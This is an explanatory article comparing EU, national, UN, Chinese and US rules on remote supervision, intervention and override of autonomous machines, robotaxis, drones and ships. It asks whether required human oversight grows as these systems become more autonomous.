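The supervisor can stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. The machine may accept these orders only when the supervisor can see its movements and working area, directly or on a screen, and the machine's protective devices are working. This condition is sensible for starting a machine, but read literally, it would also block a stop order from a supervisor whose camera has just failed.

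The machine must keep performing its own safety functions while it carries out a supervisor's order. It must also work inside a protected enclosure or detect nearby people, animals and obstacles, or both.

The same regulation sets different rules for remote-controlled machines, whose driver directs every movement. These machines must stop at once if the driver loses control or an expected signal doesn't arrive in time. If a manufacturer turns a remote-controlled digger into an autonomous one, the remote operator therefore has less control, and the machine itself must perform more safety functions.

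The EU's AI Act better supports the claim that oversight must get stronger as autonomy grows. Article 14 requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which can include AI safety components in machinery, and the oversight must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The people overseeing the system must be able, as far as is appropriate, to understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, disregard its output and stop it in a safe state.

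More autonomy can mean more oversight under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, but the oversight need not be central. A worker with a stop button beside a robot could satisfy the requirement. Article 14 does not apply directly to cars, aircraft or ships, which have their own approval laws. It was originally due to apply from August 2026, and from August 2027 for AI in products such as machinery. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028.

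### Driverless vehicles in Europe

EU approval rules let a manufacturer build a driverless vehicle with no remote operator. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers vehicles that drive themselves in a defined area, on a fixed route or in a car park. The original version, since amended, provides for a "remote intervention operator" only if the manufacturer's safety concept includes one.

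That operator may ask the vehicle to stop safely, confirm a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes while stationary, or change its route. After a safety stop, the operator may also ask it to move to a better place at no more than 6 km/h. But the operator must not drive the vehicle. The vehicle has to detect the limits of its operational design domain, diagnose its faults and stop in the safest possible place.

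If the manufacturer includes a remote operator, the vehicle needs cameras inside and out, a way for passengers to call the operator, and doors the operator can open. Passengers must be able to request a stop even if there is no remote operator.

Under one provision relevant to the Cruise accident, a vehicle that has crashed must aim to stop and reach a minimal risk condition. It may not resume normal operation until its own checks, an operator or both have confirmed that it is safe. This rule might not have prevented what the Cruise car did, because the car pulled over as a safety response rather than to resume its journey.

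Germany's road traffic act, as amended in 2021, requires every vehicle with an "autonomous driving function" to have a technical supervisor, a person who can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres it proposes. The vehicle must still be able to drive without the supervisor watching it constantly. If it loses its radio link, it must put itself into a minimal risk condition in the safest possible place. This requirement reduces the danger of a mass stoppage like the one in Wuhan but does not remove it.

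Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 counts a vehicle as travelling autonomously only if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings so that they can intervene immediately. A car that needs a remote person ready to brake would therefore not qualify.

When a vehicle has no responsible user on board, the act still requires a licensed operator to deal with problems that arise during the journey. Another company, which obtains the authorisation for the vehicle, is responsible for how the vehicle drives, and regulators can suspend that authorisation. The government said in 2025 that it aimed to bring the whole act into effect in the second half of 2027.

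In France, a remote operator needs authorisation and a driving licence for the type of vehicle involved, according to DGITM (2024), a directorate of the French transport ministry. A separate supervisor checks that operators follow the procedures. The dispute over Waymo's agents in the Philippines is partly about whether the United States should also regulate who can work as remote staff.

### The UN rules and remote help

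In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. The regulations take two legal forms because countries belong to different treaties.

UN Regulation No. 185 is for members of a treaty under which countries recognise one another's vehicle approvals. It is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the members of the draft on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. Each country has to bring Global Technical Regulation No. 26 into its own law. The United States takes part in the treaty behind this regulation, and NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that a country may decline to adopt a regulation if it gives the reason.

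Both regulations rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its evidence that the system is safe, and reports from vehicles in use, according to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This approach requires central monitoring of the fleet's data but not live monitoring of the vehicles.

The regulations barely cover live remote help. According to a proposal described in GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*, the text refers to "remote" functions 19 times but defines only remote termination, which disables an automated driving feature until somebody lifts the order.

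Britain has proposed separating remote termination from fleet management (where staff only observe), remote assistance and remote driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), which summarises vehicle-regulation documents. The British paper also suggests possible requirements for what a vehicle should do when expected remote support does not arrive. Such a rule would have applied to the waiting cars in the San Francisco blackout.

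Guidance will fill some of the gaps, but it is not binding. Draft wording in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* explains that the regulations specify when a vehicle must reach its stopped state, but not how it gets there or exactly what that state is. GlobalAutoRegs reports that another draft describes remote intervention as help with tactical decisions while the system continues to do all the driving. The EU places a similar limit on remote operators.

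Countries are also still negotiating how much control the person in the driver's seat should have. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road-safety group want some automated systems to begin handing over control only if the user is available to drive. They also propose letting the system take control back if the user is not driving safely. Both proposals would make the occupant's override conditional, to protect people from a driver who takes the wheel while half asleep.

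These questions may stay open for some time. In November, seven participants, including China, the EU and the United States, proposed a timetable with the last round of draft amendments due by January 2029, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide.

### China's national standard and its stricter cities

China's rules for building driverless cars place most requirements on the vehicle, but some of its cities also require a large remote staff. The national standard, GB 44721-2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027 and covers Level 3 and Level 4 systems. These systems must drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive human driver, and regulators will review the manufacturer's safety organisation and evidence before independent testers check the vehicle, according to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*.

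Under China's mandatory national standard, a Level 3 car must monitor whether its driver is ready to take over, and must bring itself to a minimal risk condition if the driver does not respond. A Level 4 car must manage risks without relying on remote assistance for the driving task, as News18a's *China Unveils First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving* reports.

Remote assistance remains possible. EVMagz reported that the draft allowed it for Level 4 vehicles, for example from a robotaxi control centre. TechNode lists it among the subjects of the final text. Neither report describes a duty to monitor every car remotely.

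The "mandatory deactivation override" mentioned in CNA's *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) more likely refers to the user's ability to turn the system off than to a switch in a control centre. News18a's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) places deactivation among the rules on how people in the car interact with the system, and says the process must be safe.

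City rules go further. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* summarises measures that Shanghai published in November 2026 for test and demonstration vehicles. Each vehicle must have its own remote safety officer by default, but with approval one officer may cover up to three vehicles. Companies must send staff to a stranded driverless vehicle within 15 minutes and suspend operations after certain serious crashes. Jiangmen, in Guangdong province, also requires at least one officer for every three vehicles. Chongqing's law expressly includes remote takeover through a cloud platform.

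For 1,000 vehicles on the road, Shanghai's default would require 1,000 officers on duty, and its most lenient ratio would require 334. At Waymo's ratio of 43 vehicles per agent, 24 people would be enough. The jobs differ because Waymo's agents wait for requests, but the comparison shows how many more staff a monitoring rule can require. Shanghai's rule also allows staffing to fall with the authorities' approval, whereas a rule based on the idea that oversight must grow with autonomy would increase central oversight as vehicles became more capable.

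A draft revision of China's road traffic law, published in August 2026, would hold the manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic violations committed while the automated system was driving. A company that blamed something else would have to prove it. The authorities could also order the company to suspend a risky system. Such an order could target one manufacturer's defect, unlike the permit freeze after Wuhan.

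### The United States and the missing steering wheel

US federal rules do not require anyone to monitor a robotaxi remotely. NHTSA plans voluntary guidance with a chapter on remote assistance and operational oversight, but it is accepting comments on the proposed topics until July 2027. Meanwhile, it investigates defects and oversees recalls after vehicles are on the road.

NHTSA is also removing requirements for controls inside the car. ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) reports that on 30 July the agency cleared Amazon's Zoox to charge for rides in vehicles without steering wheels, once it gets state and local permission. In June, the agency had proposed letting robotaxis omit brake pedals too. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, argues that the old rules assumed a human driver, which these vehicles do not have.

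Passengers lose little when a robotaxi has no steering wheel, because the companies do not expect them to drive. The loss matters more to the emergency services. A police officer in Austin was able to move a Waymo out of an ambulance's way because the car had a steering wheel. Without one, the officer would have had to depend on the vehicle's software, a remote agent or a tow truck.

The EU's approval rules allow a local alternative, in which a person standing within 10 metres moves a driverless vehicle by remote control, at up to 6 km/h and with the vehicle in direct view. A device like this could restore much of firefighters' ability to move a vehicle that has no steering wheel, provided that the company controlled who could use it. Draft UN guidance would let manufacturers decide how a vehicle responds to a police officer. It could follow the officer's instructions by itself, rely on remote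 intervention or let the officer drive, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

The states decide who may operate on their roads. California requires driverless vehicles to have a communication link that both reports their location and status and lets remote staff talk to passengers. Under a state law that took effect in July 2026, an emergency official can send a geofence to the company, which then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The official cannot use the order to steer any car. California can also restrict or withdraw a company's permission, as it did with Waymo on the freeways.

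Texas has less demanding rules, which don't require anyone to watch commercial driverless vehicles on the road. The vehicles now need state authorisation and must be able to reach a minimal risk condition if their driving system fails. Companies must tell emergency services how to reach their support staff and how to deal with their vehicles. The state can suspend or restrict an authorisation if the vehicles endanger the public.

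### Drones and ships keep a person in charge

The FAA has proposed rules, called Part 108, for drones that fly out of their operator's sight. Each operator would appoint an operations supervisor with overall responsibility for its flights. Where the operation needs one, a flight coordinator would oversee individual aircraft and step in if necessary. The aircraft would have to be automated enough that people gave them simple instructions instead of working the flight controls directly.

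Drone companies would also use shared data services to exchange flight plans and avoid each other's routes. These services would provide information that a drone's own sensors can't, but no single central controller would manage all drone traffic.

The rules for avoiding crewed aircraft are more controversial. Under the proposal, pilots whose aircraft do not broadcast their position would have to give way to drones in some conditions, with exceptions such as flights arriving at or leaving airports. This would shift some of the responsibility for avoiding collisions from drones to private pilots, who would have to buy equipment or watch for drones, which are small and hard to see. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reports that the FAA reopened public comments on this point in January, and that the Government Accountability Office later found gaps in the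 FAA's planning for collision avoidance.

The White House had been reviewing the final rule since 10 July and had not finished by 3 December 2026, four days before a deadline set by Congress.

Shipping has kept the strongest human authority. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, has been developing a code for autonomous cargo ships on the principle that every ship, however autonomous, has a human master. The master may work on shore but must be able to intervene when necessary. The IMO planned to adopt a voluntary code in May 2026 and a mandatory one by July 2030, which would take effect in January 2032.

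This is more practical for ships than for cars. In open water, a person often has minutes to act, and a shipping company has far fewer ships than a taxi firm has cars. But a ship far from shore can lose its satellite link, so it still needs a safe fallback of its own.

### The rules side by side

The table separates rules in force from those that are only proposed or have yet to take effect.

| Rule and status | Must someone monitor? | Must someone outside be able to intervene? | With what power? | Who holds it? | What must the machine do alone? |
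|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation, from January 2027 | Yes where relevant, but not constantly | Yes where relevant | Stop, start, move to safety | Supervisor | Keep its safety functions working, and avoid people or stay in a protected zone |
| EU AI Act, Article 14, not yet applicable to machinery | Yes, in proportion to risk and autonomy | Someone must, but not necessarily from a distance | Disregard output, halt safely | People assigned to oversee it | Halt in a safe state |
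| EU driverless-vehicle approval, in force | Fleet data yes, live watching no | No, remote operator optional | Request a stop, confirm a manoeuvre, no driving | Remote operator if there is one; passengers can request a stop | All driving, fault detection and safe stops |
| Germany, in force | A supervisor must be available, but need not watch constantly | Yes | Deactivate, approve manoeuvres | Technical supervisor | Drive, and stop safely if the link fails |
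| UK 2024 Act, partly in effect | Operator must deal with problems | Yes, when no user is in charge | Left to detailed rules | Licensed operator | Drive without anyone ready to intervene immediately |
| UN regulations, approved in June 2026 | Manufacturer monitors vehicles in use | Remote help largely undefined | Remote termination is defined | Depends on the system and national law | All driving and the fallback, unless a user is the fallback |
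| China's GB 44721-2026, from July 2027 | Driver readiness at Level 3 | Remote assistance allowed | Assistance, not the driving task, at Level 4 | User, or company staff | Reach a minimal risk condition |
| Shanghai test rules, in force | Yes, one officer for one to three vehicles | Yes | Remote safety intervention | Company's safety officer | Respond safely when immobilised |
| US federal rules, in force | No live monitoring | No | Recalls and investigations | NHTSA, acting through the company | Meet vehicle safety standards or obtain an exemption |
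| California, in force | Location and status | Yes | Communicate, keep cars out of an area, withdraw permission | Company and public officials | Drive within its approved conditions |
| Texas, in force | No live monitoring | Support staff must be reachable | Suspend or restrict authorisation | State | Reach a minimal risk condition |
| US drones, Part 108, proposed | Yes, to an extent that depends on the operation | Yes where needed | Simple instructions | Operations supervisor or flight coordinator | Control its own flight |
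| IMO ship code, voluntary stage first | Yes | Yes | Intervene when necessary | Master, on board or ashore | Enter a safe fallback state |

### Does the required power rise with autonomy?

Rules often require someone to be in charge remotely once nobody on board is responsible for driving. Germany requires a technical supervisor for a vehicle that needs no driver, but not for a Level 3 car, whose driver must be ready to take over. Britain likewise requires a licensed operator only for journeys without a responsible user in the vehicle. This supports part of the growth version, because a new central role appears as autonomy increases.

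The person who supervises a driverless vehicle usually has less power than the driver they replace. German supervisors can approve manoeuvres or deactivate the vehicle but don't have to steer it, and the EU forbids remote operators to drive an approved driverless vehicle. The IMO would keep a ship's master's authority the same at every degree of autonomy. Only Article 14 of the EU's AI Act expressly ties the strength of oversight to how autonomous the system is, and it allows the overseer to be in the same room as the system.

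Most of the driver's other duties go to the vehicle and the company. The vehicle has to notice a fault and stop, as a driver would. The company has to show in advance that this works, study what happens on the road and, under China's draft law, answer for traffic violations.

The EU's approval rules require a driverless vehicle to have a recorder, which can help explain what went wrong. It must log faults, safety stops, collisions, each request to a remote operator and each reply. If regulators could obtain the logs, the requests and replies would help answer the questions that seven US companies refused to answer for Senator Markey. The rules recommend room for 2,500 entries, meant to last six months. A robotaxi that sent 20 requests a day and received 20 replies would fill the recorder in about two months, even without any faults or collisions, and would then start overwriting the oldest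 entries.

China has required automated-driving recorders in new types of vehicle. In September 2026, its Supreme People's Court advised that when a court needs data to establish the cause of a crash, it may order companies to hand over true and complete data. Such records make it harder for a company to blame the wrong person.

The laws therefore only weakly support the idea that override must become stronger as autonomy grows. They more strongly support central monitoring in the broader sense of collecting evidence from many vehicles. But the laws also reflect politics, habit and what companies could already build, so they do not show what safe operation needs. Shanghai's staffing rule might be far too strict, or Texas's rule too lax.

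### What the rules cost and whether they work

Manufacturers would generally prefer one demanding standard to many different ones. Their international association, OICA, welcomed the UN regulations and asked for further harmonisation of the rules on using automated vehicles. SESEC, which advises European companies on Chinese standards, expects China's standard to reduce uncertainty but raise the cost of market entry for unprepared companies. It recommends that they check how the Chinese requirements differ from the international ones and what compliance would cost.

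Requiring a new approval for each change to an AI model would also take time and could delay urgent repairs. The Netherlands has proposed regulating how manufacturers manage AI development, partly so that model updates do not need re-approval. But updates can introduce dangerous behaviour, as when some Waymo cars drove past school buses after an update in September 2025. Regulators could limit both problems by letting manufacturers send small repairs quickly but requiring outside tests for updates that change how a car responds to children, emergency vehicles or roadworks.

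Critics think regulators already trust manufacturers too much. Peter Kurdock of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety told the Associated Press that Zoox's application contained "lots of promises" but no data to support them. The FIA, which represents motoring clubs and motor sport, is more concerned about ordinary owners. It argues in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that responsibility should not pass to the user while the system is driving. A rule that requires the user to take over when the system can't continue comes close to shifting that responsibility if the car gives too little warning.

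Nobody seems to have published a comparison of safety under the different supervision rules. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety says most US companies do not report how many miles their automated vehicles drive. Without mileage, a company with ten crashes in a million miles looks as safe as one with ten crashes in ten million. Automated vehicles also report many minor incidents that human drivers would not, so a simple comparison with ordinary traffic makes them look worse than they are.

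NHTSA has simplified its crash-reporting rules to reduce the burden on companies and focus on safety-critical information. Fewer trivial reports could make the data easier to use, but the data would still lack the number of miles driven.

Even with complete records of deaths, it would take a long time to tell whether a rule works. The European Commission suggests a possible target for new driverless vehicles of no more than one death per ten million hours of operation. A fleet of 4,000 robotaxis driving 15 hours a day would accumulate about 22 million hours a year, so the target allows about two deaths a year. A fleet of 100 driving the same hours each day would take about 18 years to reach ten million hours, so a small operator could miss the target badly and still have no deaths for years.

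Near misses accumulate faster than crashes. The Commission tested whether measures of following distance and time to collision could distinguish crashes from normal driving, using records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The better measure, based on following distance, scored 0.883 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The records came from human drivers, so regulators would have to check that the same measures work for robotaxis, which may brake and follow other vehicles differently.

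A useful test of supervision rules would compare crashes, near misses, blocked roads and remote interventions per mile in cities with similar traffic but different staffing requirements. It would also have to record the outcome of each intervention, because otherwise one that prevents a collision would count the same as one that wrongly sends a car past a school bus.
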